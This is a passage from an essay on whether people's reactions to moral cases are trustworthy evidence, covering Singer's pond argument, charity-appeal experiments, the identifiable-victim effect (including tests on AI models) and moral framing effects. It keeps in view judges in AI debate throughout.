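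In all these cases, the variation test can show which feature a reaction depends on, but not whether that feature should matter. A judge from Huck's town might react differently if the child in the pond were black. Varying the child's race would reveal the difference, but the judge would need some other reason to regard it as prejudice. Kamm and Singer could agree that nearness makes people more willing to help and still disagree about whether it should.

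### Evidence, illustration or persuasion

Unger uses "Preservationists" for those who treat almost every reaction to a case as good evidence about our moral values. For them, a principle has to fit both the strict response to the pond and the lenient response to the Envelope. He counts Kamm as close to this view. "Liberationists", including Unger and, he thinks, Singer, hold that many reactions come from sources far removed from our values. They take the strict response to the pond as showing what we value and try to explain why the lenient response to the Envelope obscures it. Unger looks for the causes in how conspicuous the need is and in futility thinking.

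Unger openly says that the Liberationist starts with moral commitments, among them that a person must do a lot for innocent people in need, and uses these to decide which reactions to trust. This makes the cases less independent as evidence than they first appear. An opponent could instead trust our reaction to the Envelope and explain away our reaction to the pond, perhaps by arguing that the sight of a dying child overwhelms everything else. Unger mentions the view that it would be all right to let the child drown, but he calls it "repellently implausible" and confines it to footnotes. Most readers will agree with him, but they will be relying on their reaction to the pond.

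In 1972 Singer didn't seem to need such a reaction. To the objection that most people don't condemn those who spend money on luxuries, he replied that the way people judge "has nothing to do with the validity of my conclusion". He held that the conclusion stands, however strange it looks, unless someone rejects the principle or finds a fault in the argument. This is less even-handed than Rawls's method, in which a firm judgment about a case can force a change in the principle. Singer uses the pond to recommend his principle to readers but doesn't count their response to the Envelope against it.

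Singer later became more openly distrustful of moral intuitions. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he argued that many common ones are products of evolution and that a moral theory need not fit them. This argument helps him dismiss people's indifference to distant strangers. But the urge to save a nearby child is at least as likely to have evolved, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the indifference, it seems to discredit the urge too.

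Singer can reply that his argument never depended on the urge. Step 2 and the appeal to impartiality could rest on reflection, and the pond could be only an illustration, which fits the way he introduced it. But a reader who accepted the principle because of the child would then need another reason to accept it, and Singer would have to replace the argument about the idle bystanders, which relies on readers' reactions. In a debate, the side that used the pond could not fairly dismiss its opponent's cases as evolved prejudice without explaining why the pond should be exempt.

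### Separating the story from the argument

Experiments can measure what moves people to act on Singer's conclusion, though they can't show whether it is true. *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) reports a study by a team that included Singer. They recruited 1,260 American adults and analysed the 975 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each participant received $1.50 and a chance to win another $100, and decided in advance how much of the $100 to give to a charity working on global poverty if they won.

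The "rational" appeal contained a mention of the child in the pond, the claim that all lives have equal moral worth, and an evolutionary explanation of why nearby children move us more than distant ones. The "emotional" appeal described Aisha, a girl in Chad whom a charity had helped, and included a photograph. Charities favour such appeals because of the identifiable-victim effect, the reported tendency to give more to one particular person than to a group described by numbers. Two groups read both appeals in opposite orders, and a control group read neither.

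| What participants read | Number analysed | Mean donation out of $100 | Mean rating of "I feel upset" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 196 | $35.66 | 1.46 |
| Rational appeal | 197 | $41.83 | 1.76 |
| Emotional appeal | 200 | $45.51 | 1.70 |
| Emotional, then rational | 195 | $43.94 | 1.88 |
| Rational, then emotional | 187 | $47.40 | 1.78 |

Each appeal alone raised donations above the control group's, and the two did not differ significantly. Combining them did not raise donations significantly further. The evidence for the rational appeal is fairly weak. Its effect is significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.036), which can detect an effect in only one direction, but the 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

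The wording of the appeals makes it even harder to attribute the extra $6 to the argument. Both appeals began with the same paragraph about children facing hunger, unsafe water and disease, which the control group never saw. That paragraph alone might account for some or all of the increase. Readers of the rational appeal were also about as upset as those who saw Aisha. Lindauer and colleagues accept that their labels are rough and that the argument may have worked partly or entirely through emotion.

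Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022), in *Engaging Charitable Giving*, drew a sharper contrast between narrative and argument. Across four experiments, online participants read an argument for giving, a true story about a child a charity had helped, both together, or a control text, such as a passage from a school physics book. Donations were hypothetical in the first experiment. In the other three, participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity.

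One story concerned Mamtha, a ten-year-old whose family worked in a sand mine to pay off a debt that kept growing, until a charity and local officials freed them. She went back to school and now wants to be a doctor. The argument set out seven numbered claims, including Singer's principle but not the pond, and concluded that it is wrong not to donate. In *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants*, Schwitzgebel (2022) reports that in the first experiment with real money, people who read the argument gave about $4, the same as the control group. Those who read the story gave about $1 more, and adding the argument to the story made no detectable difference.

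Across the series, with about 200 to 300 people in each group, the stories consistently raised donations, but only some of the arguments did. The effects appeared to depend on "narrative transportation", a measure of how much a text engages a reader's emotions, mental imagery and interest.

The two arguments differed in more than the pond, so we can't conclude that Singer's principle persuades people only when the pond comes with it. Lindauer, commenting on Schwitzgebel's report, pointed out that Mamtha's story is much more concrete than the argument and ends with her problem solved. He also worried that readers of the argument might feel scolded. A cleaner test would give two groups the same argument and include the pond for only one of them.

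A later contest shows that arguments can do better. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman invited people to write arguments for giving, and banned narratives and vivid descriptions, though Schwitzgebel admits in *Nautilus* that even a plain account of human suffering isn't emotionally neutral. *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) describes a test of all 90 entries on about 9,000 people, who again had a chance of winning $10. The most successful entry was adapted from the rational appeal by Lindauer and colleagues and included the pond. Its readers gave an average of $4.88, against $3.40 for the others. But it also told them that $5 could buy a mosquito net and save a life, and only about 100 people read it, so its success can't all be attributed to the pond.

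The most recent comparison, *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025), again found that a story raised the most money. A recipient's own testimony raised more than a Singer-style argument or a set of facts about a cash-transfer programme, though all three raised more than the control text. The researchers then changed the figures in the facts, so that one version described a highly effective programme and the other a programme that barely helped. Average donations were about the same for both, so it seems that including figures made the appeal more persuasive but donors did not take into account how effective the programme was.

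In an exchange with readers, Schwitzgebel acknowledges that his results are compatible with people donating when they ought not to. Lindauer and colleagues note that some philosophers would count an argument's power to motivate as one of its merits, alongside validity and soundness. That may be reasonable when the aim is to raise donations. A judge deciding whether Singer is right needs to separate the argument's power to motivate from its validity and soundness, since an argument's success with donors may have little to do with the steps that support its conclusion.

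The contest entries suggest how much they can differ. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, the fuller analysis of the 90 entries, found that arguments did better when they mentioned children, the specific effects of a donation, or large benefits at low cost. Mentioning the equivalence of persons was less predictive of donations, although Singer relies on impartiality to extend the pond case to Bengal. Addressing counterarguments was also less predictive, and in Schwitzgebel's simpler analysis the entries that did so raised slightly less than the rest, $3.29 against $3.45. A debater rewarded for donations would have learned to mention children and not to address objections.

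## One named child against statistics: the identifiable-victim effect

Lindauer and colleagues modelled their appeal about Aisha on an earlier one about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) compared the appeal about Rokia with statistics about millions of hungry people. They tested whether donors gave more to help one particular child, and whether teaching donors about this difference in giving would change what they gave. A judge in an AI debate often faces the same contrast, when one side describes a person and the other cites a total.

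### Rokia and the millions

The experimenters approached people sitting alone in the student centre of a Pennsylvania university and paid them five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. They also gave them an envelope and a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of a child named Rokia, described her as desperately poor and at risk of starvation, and said that a gift would change her life for the better. Others gave only statistics, such as that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi and that over 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately.

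In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a Texan child who fell down a well in 1987 and received over $700,000 in donations. In another experiment, with 165 people, some did arithmetic and others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby" before reading the letter.

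| Before deciding, participants | Mean gift for Rokia | Mean gift for statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the letter | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Read the lesson, then the letter | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Answered questions about feelings, then read the letter | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Did arithmetic, then read the letter | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson halved gifts for Rokia and made no significant difference to gifts for the statistical victims. People also gave less for Rokia after doing arithmetic than after answering questions about feelings. Because everyone did one of these two tasks, we can't tell whether the arithmetic lowered the gifts or the questions raised them.

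Another experiment, with 159 people, tested a letter that added the statistics to Rokia's photograph and story. People who read it gave an average of $1.43, even though the money would still go to Rokia. Those who saw Rokia alone gave $2.38, and those who saw only the statistics gave $1.14.

Small and colleagues think that a vivid individual arouses quick sympathy, which deliberate thought can weaken. They think statistics arouse little sympathy, and that thinking about them doesn't add any. The participants' ratings fit this only partly. Those who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics, and the lesson did not significantly change anyone's reported feelings. Among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, those who felt more tended to give more (r = 0.55), and the link was weaker in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39). With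 only about 30 people in each group, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance. If it is real, the lesson may have left people's sympathy intact but made them less willing to act on it.

The two letters differed in more than the number of victims, since only Rokia's had a photograph and a promise about what the money would do. Small and Loewenstein had run a much cleaner variation test in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). They asked people to help the charity Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family, and told some that the family "has been selected" and others that it "will be selected". Neither group learned anything else about the family, yet people gave more when the charity had already chosen it.

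### How the finding has fared

In 2005 the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that identifying victims raised donations only when there was a single victim. One sick child with a name and a face aroused more distress and received more money than a group of eight children identified the same way. A later attempt to repeat one of their experiments, with 1,835 Americans and imaginary money, found no such advantage.

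Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley's meta-analysis (2016) pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only r = 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports their effect as d = 0.10 (a tenth of a standard deviation) for single victims and close to zero for identified groups. If gifts varied as much as in the first Rokia experiment, the single-victim effect would be about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 gap in that experiment.

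Even the small average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for this, the estimate fell to r = 0.002. They also repeated the lesson and the combined letter from the Rokia experiments in a large preregistered study. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. Whether people read about one child or many explained 0.0% of the variation in their gifts, and the 95% confidence interval reached 0.3%. The participants were giving imaginary money, so an effect on real donations remains possible.

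The identifiable-victim effect therefore looks very small at best, and may not exist in many settings. Rokia's $2.83 is a poor basis for estimating how far a name will sway a judge. This doesn't undermine the evidence that stories raise donations, because most of those experiments compared a story with an unrelated text or with no appeal at all. Maier and colleagues suggest that the real problem may be insensitivity to scale, since their participants offered about as much for one child as for millions.

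### The same appeal put to AI models

The judge in a debate may be an AI model, so it is useful to know whether models show the effect. In March and April 2026, Raiyan gave 16 models versions of the Rokia experiments and asked how much of an imaginary $5 they would donate. On average they gave $4.06 to an identified victim and $3.79 to victims described by statistics, but not every model favored the identified victim. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave $4.36 to the identified victim and $3.18 to the statistical ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to the identified victim and $3.95 to the statistical ones.

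Asking the models to reason step by step widened the average gap, while asking them to reason about lives saved per dollar removed it. Almost all the models could describe the identifiable-victim effect correctly. Reading a lesson about it didn't change how much they gave to the identified victim, but it lowered their gifts to the statistical victims by about 18 cents. Raiyan presents this as a close parallel to the original result, although people in the original study gave less to Rokia, the identified victim.

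This is weak evidence about how a model would behave as a judge. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt told the model to answer as a study participant would. Raiyan also reused the published wording about Rokia, which the models had probably met in training, so a model that favoured her may have been imitating the famous result. His claim that the effect is about twice as large as in people is doubtful, because it compares differences between repeated runs of the models with differences between human donors. The variation between models is more useful. Developers who want an AI judge would have to test the model they plan to use, since human experiments don't show which way it will lean.

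### Too much for one, or too little for many?

Suppose a donor would give $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the millions. If all lives matter equally, this is inconsistent, but the donor could correct it by giving less for Rokia or more for the others. Small and colleagues say that their experiments can't show which amount is the mistake, because there is no agreed correct amount to give. After the lesson, people consistently gave about $1.30 for either, but this doesn't show that they were right to give less for Rokia rather than more for the others. The Habitat for Humanity experiment leaves the same question open. A family doesn't need a house more because a charity has already picked it, so the difference in gifts is arbitrary, but people may have given too much to the chosen family or too little to the unchosen one.

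The main reason to think people feel too much for a single victim is that their generosity goes where it does little good. Small and Loewenstein point out that the money sent to Baby Jessica could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. In another essay, Loewenstein and Small describe how Americans rushed to give blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although hospitals needed no more than usual. A large surplus had to be destroyed.

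The psychologist Paul Bloom takes this criticism much further in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what you think another person feels. He distinguishes this from compassion, which is caring about people without sharing their pain. He compares empathy to a spotlight because it picks out one person and leaves the rest in the dark, and because people tend to point it at those close or similar to them. He asks readers to imagine a girl who becomes very ill from a faulty vaccine. Anyone who sees her suffer may want to end the vaccination programme, even if a dozen other children, whom nobody can identify in advance, would die without it.

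Bloom also cites an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Participants who had imagined how she felt were much more willing to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with stronger claims. Empathy led them to treat the other children unfairly.

One can argue that people feel too little for the many. Rokia's situation is terrible, and strong concern for a child who may starve is fitting. If millions of other children are in similar danger, a reader who stays calm on seeing the total is feeling too little. Slovic calls this "psychic numbing", meaning that feeling fails to grow with the number of lives at risk and may even shrink. A story about one child can then help readers understand what the statistic means.

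People may go numb partly to protect themselves. In a 2011 study by Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne, people reported less compassion for eight children from Darfur than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for a donation. In a 2015 reply to Bloom, Cameron, Michael Inzlicht and William Cunningham used such findings to argue that empathy is narrow largely because people choose when to feel it, so they could also choose to extend it. That answers part of Bloom's criticism. But nobody can feel a million times as much for a million children, so even someone determined to empathise widely would eventually have to rely on the numbers instead of their feelings.

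Another reply is that people would give less without empathy. Small and colleagues suggest that money spent on one famous child could have done more elsewhere, but that donors might have kept the money if there had been no such child. In their own study, teaching people about this bias reduced giving to a named child without increasing giving to statistical victims. Bloom could answer that compassion can also motivate giving, and that the lesson warned people about a bias without encouraging compassion.

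This reply matters to a charity trying to raise money, but much less to a judge deciding which answer is right. For the judge, the two criticisms are compatible, because pity for Rokia may be entirely fitting and still be a bad way to compare her claim with other people's. The judge can learn from her story what hunger does to a child, but needs the figures to know how many children are hungry.

### Answering a name with a number

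In an AI debate about Bloom's vaccine, the debater who wants to suspend the programme might name the sick girl and describe her illness. If people feel too much for the one child, the judge should discount some of this reaction, and the opponent can correct it by citing the dozen expected deaths. If people feel too little for the many, the judge need not distrust the pity for the girl, but the number alone may not be enough, so the opponent should also describe what the disease does to a child.

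That is harder for the opponent, because nobody knows which dozen children would die, so there is no name or photograph to show. The opponent could truthfully describe a child who died in an earlier outbreak, but presenting an invented child as one of the dozen would be a lie. When one side's victims already exist and the other's are only predicted, the first side has better material for a story, whether or not it is right.

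One possible rule comes from *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can identify what biases news readers. It counts a named victim as a source of bias only when the article leaves out or plays down the wider evidence. A reporter may describe the death of a girl called Emma if the reporter also says that the disease kills about 4,000 children a year in the region. Under this rule, the debater who names the sick girl would also have to say how many children the vaccine protects. The rule is attractive on either view of the mistake because the judge gets both the story and the total, but it can't guarantee that the judge will weigh them properly.

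Some evidence suggests that comparing options helps counter the identifiable-victim effect. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, ran ten experiments with 9,187 people, including two on identified victims. In the most direct comparison, one medical project could save a single identified patient and another could save three unidentified patients. People did not prefer the project that would save the identified patient.

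Erlandsson draws on a theory that explains why seeing both options matters. Most people agree that saving more lives is better, but it is hard to judge whether three is a lot without something to compare it with. In an earlier experiment, some people saw only one second-hand dictionary. Those shown one with 5,000 entries and a perfect cover offered more than those shown one with 10,000 entries and a torn cover, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. A donor who reads only about Rokia is like someone who sees one dictionary, whereas a debate judge hears both sides. That should help in the vaccine debate, at least if the debaters make the numbers as easy to compare as one and three.

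However, some statistics give no reason to reject a story's appeal. Those in the combined Rokia letter described more hungry people but no better way to spend the money, yet they seemed to reduce gifts by 40%. This resembles Unger's "futility thinking", since the existence of other hungry children is no reason to leave Rokia hungry. Lindauer and colleagues saw no significant drop when they added Singer's argument to Aisha's story, so giving people reasons may not discourage them in the way that bare totals can. An opponent who shows that the same money would feed ten children elsewhere gives the judge a reason to spend it there, but merely saying that millions of others are starving doesn't answer the case for helping Rokia.

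The opponent might instead warn the judge about the identifiable-victim effect. In the first Rokia experiment, such a warning halved donations, though it contained no information about how hungry Rokia was. To be fair, the opponent would have to add that later research found little or no effect, but a debater trained only to win has no reason to do so.

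## The same choice in different words: framing effects

The letter about Rokia contained facts that the statistics left out. But people's judgments can also change when the facts stay the same and only their wording or order differs. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they asked students to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes and were to assume that the exact consequences of each were known. One group read descriptions of those consequences in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

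| Version | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Die | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die, so the certain programme is the same in both versions, and so is the gamble. On average, the gamble also saves 200 people. A cautious person can reasonably prefer the certain programme, and a bolder person can reasonably prefer the gamble, but neither has a reason to switch when the wording changes from "saved" to "die".

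Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to visual perspectives, which change how a thing looks without changing the thing. This is awkward for anyone who thinks of moral reactions as a kind of perception. Someone unsure of a building's shape can walk round it, but a judge who has read only one version of a choice may not realise there is another.

### Trolleys and philosophers

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which someone would die whatever they chose. In the best known of these, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and pulling a lever would send it onto a side track where it would kill one. Half of the participants read a wording about killing, and half read one about saving. More of them agreed with pulling the lever when the wording mentioned the five it would save than when it mentioned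 the one it would kill. The order of the dilemmas also affected answers in a series made up of one kind of dilemma, but it had no major effect in two other series.

These wordings differ more than the two versions of the disease problem do, because "five saved" and "one killed" are separate facts. A debater who points out that the lever will kill someone is raising a relevant point. The effect is troubling because the participants already knew both facts, yet weighed them differently depending on which one was repeated in the question.

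Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers about as much as other people. They then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruiting 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated a case called Switch, which resembles the lever case. Some also rated Push, where the only way to save the five is to shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into the path of a runaway boxcar.

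The share of people who gave the two acts the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. People rated Push as fairly bad in either order. On a seven-point scale of badness, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, after Push or a variant where a lever drops someone into the boxcar's path.

The participants also answered problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned lives saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and think about how they might respond if the case were described differently. They took nearly twice as long as the rest, but the framing and order effects were no smaller. The effects were also not detectably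 smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics or who said they already had stable opinions about the cases.

Fifteen seconds is little time to reflect, but 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and 62% knew about framing effects. A philosopher filling in a questionnaire is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain. Many of these answers would therefore satisfy most of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, but those conditions don't rule out the influence of an unnoticed frame.

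Some researchers think these effects are less irrational than they look. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make it reasonable to choose differently under the two wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that framing should then have affected choices just as much on the second problem people read, which used the same kind of wording. Instead, people's choices moved closer to an even split after they had read a similar problem with the opposite frame.

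Order effects may have a better defence. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* discuss evidence from Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann that one dilemma can draw attention to part of the causal structure of the next. Someone who has just read about pushing the hiker may notice more clearly that pulling the switch also leads to a person's death. That reader may have learned something that a reader who began with Switch had not. To test this, an experimenter could let people revise their first rating after reading the second case. A judge in a debate can already revise a first impression, because the verdict comes at the end.

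It is also unclear how much the order of cases affects people's acceptance of general principles. The 2012 experiment suggested that order could change whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the later experiment, however, about 60% of the philosophers accepted the doctrine whichever case they had read first.

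Philosophers did slightly better in a newer study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that will draw it towards a fisherman. Whether the final question mentioned the swimmers or the fisherman significantly affected laypeople's answers but not moral philosophers'. Horvath and Wiegmann accept that this advantage might not hold after correcting for the number of scenarios tested. The wording of a version of the disease problem still affected the philosophers' answers.

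### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses such findings against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any inference from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in steps:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless an inference confirms them.
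2. If framing can affect a moral intuition, that intuition is unreliable in the circumstances where this happens.
3. Framing affects people's intuitions about right and wrong in a wide range of circumstances.
4. We should be aware that it does.
5. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions are not justified unless an inference confirms them.

The argument doesn't depend on knowing which moral claims are true. If someone condemns pulling the lever under one wording and would have approved of it under another, at least one of those answers is mistaken.

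Demaree-Cotton accepts step 1 but thinks step 2 is too strong. Eyesight is sometimes wrong too, and few philosophers conclude that nobody is justified in believing what they see. She thinks it matters how likely a frame is to determine the answer, which Sinnott-Armstrong never estimates. Demaree-Cotton estimates this by subtracting the percentage of people who give an answer under one frame from the percentage who give it under the other. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants read about a buyer who was a stranger before one who was a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the order determined the answer for 22% of people and made no difference for the other 78%.

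In the studies Demaree-Cotton collected, an average of about 80% of people would have given the same answer if the question had been worded the other way. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%, which is well above the 20% implied by these studies. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is good enough for a belief to be justified until something counts against it, though she admits that her intuition about this is not very strong. She also expects framing to matter less outside these experiments, because researchers tend to choose strange dilemmas on which people have no firm view, rather than questions such as whether to torture a child, where rewording would change few people's minds.

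In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2021) object to the subtraction because a difference between two groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person would change their answer. Some people may switch in the opposite direction from the majority, and opposite switches cancel out in the totals. In the car experiment, 12% said no in one order and 34% said no in the other, so between 22% and 46% of people could have switched. The share would be 46% if nobody would have said no in both orders.

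Showing the same people both frames would reveal how many change their judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgments, which is a narrower claim than one about moral intuitions in general.

McDonald and colleagues also pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive wordings, such as lives saved, with negative ones, such as lives lost. The average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50) when different people read each wording. It was 0.67 when each person read both, but that figure is on a different scale and can't be compared with the first. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for this reduced the 0.50 to 0.22 (95% confidence interval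 0.16 to 0.28).

If half of people condemn an act under one wording, an effect of 0.50 would raise that to roughly 70% under the other, and an effect of 0.22 to roughly 60%. These shifts of ten or twenty percentage points are no larger than the one Demaree-Cotton allowed for, although McDonald and colleagues say their results show that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. Their stronger argument is that her method can't measure how many people switch.

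The average also reflects responses to one puzzle more than moral judgment in general. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. Demaree-Cotton had left that problem out because participants say which programme they favour, not which would be morally right. Most of the effects in her collection concern the order of cases, which the newer analysis excludes, so the two sides have largely measured different things.

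They also disagree about how much error is too much. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues argue that this depends on the stakes, and that a small chance of error may be too high when a mistake could do serious harm. They also argue that framing would be a problem even if it affected only a minority of moral judgments. One reason to agree is that people usually can't tell whether their own judgment is affected.

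Framing may change how strongly someone holds a verdict even when the verdict stays the same. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this is a problem in itself for moral philosophy. It is also a problem for debate judges, who often have to decide which of two clearly relevant considerations has more weight.

### How a loaded wording weakens a reaction

A landlord who "ended a tenancy" and one who "threw a family onto the street" may have done the same thing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge who reads neutral descriptions condemns 80% of wrong acts and 40% of acts that are not wrong. With loaded wording, the judge condemns 95% of wrong acts and 76% of the others. The judge's condemnation is then weaker evidence that an act is wrong, because wrong acts are only 1.25 times as likely to be condemned as the others, rather than twice as likely.

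In a hypothetical set of 200 acts, 100 are wrong and 100 are not, so before reading anything the judge should give each act a 50% chance of being wrong. With neutral wording, the judge condemns 80 of the wrong acts and 40 of the others, so 80 of the 120 condemned acts (67%) are wrong. With loaded wording, the judge condemns 95 of the wrong acts and 76 of the others, so only 95 of the 171 condemned acts (56%) are wrong.

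| Wording | Wrong acts condemned | Other acts condemned | Chance the act is wrong if the judge condemns it | Chance the act is wrong if the judge does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% | 25% |
| Loaded | 95 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 56% | 17% |

A judge who doesn't notice the loaded wording will take the reaction to mean a 67% chance that the act is wrong, which is 11 percentage points too high. The reaction is still evidence, since the correct figure of 56% is above 50%. If a judge reads the loaded description and still doesn't condemn the act, that is stronger evidence that the act is not wrong than the same response to a neutral description would be.

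The loaded wording made the judge's reaction less informative because it raised condemnation of innocent acts proportionally more than condemnation of wrong ones. A vivid description could have the opposite effect. If it raised condemnation of wrong acts to 95% and left condemnation of innocent acts at 40%, a reaction of condemnation would raise the probability that the act was wrong to 70%, higher than with the neutral wording. An account of where the evicted family slept that night might work this way, if it helped the judge notice a real harm that "ended a tenancy" had hidden. So we can't tell from the strength of the feeling a description arouses whether it has made the judge's reaction more or less informative.

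Framing experiments do not fill in the table either. They show that wording changes how often people condemn an act, but we would need to know how often people condemn wrong acts and how often they condemn innocent ones. Nobody can measure those two rates directly without an agreed list of wrong acts.

### What "probability" can mean for a moral claim

If there is a moral truth about whether an eviction was wrong, then it either was or wasn't, and a 67% chance that it was wrong describes how confident someone should be given their evidence. The percentage can't mean that the same eviction is wrong two times out of three. People can also be uncertain about whether a large number is prime, even though chance doesn't determine whether it is.

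On another reading, the right answer is the one a person would give after ideal reflection, as Irving and Askell define it. The 67% is then the predicted probability that the judge would still condemn the eviction after such reflection. In practice, an experimenter could approximate this by asking some judges for a quick verdict, having them study the case under many descriptions for several weeks, and then asking for another verdict. The share of quick condemnations that survived would be a rough estimate of that probability. But it would only measure agreement with the judge's own later view, and a judge from Huck's town might reflect for weeks and remain wrong about Jim.

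Some philosophers deny that moral judgments are true or false. On their view, the number might measure how settled an attitude is, or how likely it is that condemning the eviction fits the judge's deeper commitments. Discussing their study, Horvath and Wiegmann say that bias remains a problem even if intuitions only reveal our commitments, because people can be mistaken about what they are committed to.

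*Framing Effects* quotes Kahneman's more unsettling view that in some cases there is no preference beneath the frame, and that our moral intuitions are "about descriptions, not about substance". If that were true of the eviction, a judge would react one way to "ended a tenancy" and another to "threw a family onto the street", and would have no view of the event itself for either wording to distort. The forecast about reflection would then have no definite answer, since the result would depend on which description the judge read last. The notes conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say whether moral judgments are like this.

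### Whether opponents cancel each other's frames

In the vaccine debate, one side could describe a sick child, while the other had only a prediction. Neither side has that advantage in the disease problem. If one debater says that a programme will save 200 people, the other can always add that 400 will die.

Research on political opinion suggests that hearing opposing frames can weaken framing effects. Political scientists usually study frames that emphasise different considerations, like the trolley wordings, rather than strictly equivalent descriptions. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether the government should spend more on the poor. One frame stressed giving poor people a chance to get ahead, and another stressed higher taxes. People who heard only one frame tended to move towards it, while those who heard both tended to choose the side that fitted their general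 political outlook.

James Druckman (2004) tested equivalent wordings of problems, including the disease problem. Some participants also saw the opposite wording, and others discussed the problem in groups that included people who had read the other version. Both conditions greatly reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it. Discussion among people who had all read the same version was less effective.

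Sniderman and Theriault saw the return to political principles as a success because it meant politicians couldn't sway citizens at will with a clever phrase. But if opposing frames in an AI debate only return judges to their earlier views, the debate protects them from manipulation without teaching them anything or removing any prejudices.

The frames also have to be equally strong. In a 2007 study, Dennis Chong and Druckman first asked people how persuasive they found various arguments about limiting urban growth and about allowing a hate group to hold a rally. They then showed other participants different combinations of these arguments. When two strong frames opposed each other, opinions tended to end up in between. When a strong frame opposed a weak one, opinions moved toward the strong one, even if the weak one was repeated. "Strong" here means only that people found the argument persuasive.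 In later work, they found that when days or weeks separated the competing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one.

Two copies of the same AI model would be equally skilled at finding frames, but the answers they defend may not offer equally persuasive ones. The debater with the better answer could be left with the weaker phrase. The debater who speaks last may also have an advantage, although a debate that takes 20 minutes gives the earlier frame little time to fade. (How far presentation sways judges in actual AI debates is a separate question, which researchers have tested directly.)

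These experiments usually measure average opinion, so two slanted descriptions can seem to cancel even when they leave a judge less well informed than one plain description would. In the invented example, the judge condemned 80% of wrong acts and 40% of the others under neutral wording, an average of 60%. Suppose an opponent answers the loaded description with an equally slanted defence of the landlord, and the rates become 65% and 55%. The average is still 60%, but the judge now barely distinguishes wrong acts from innocent ones, and a condemnation raises the probability of wrongness only to 54%.

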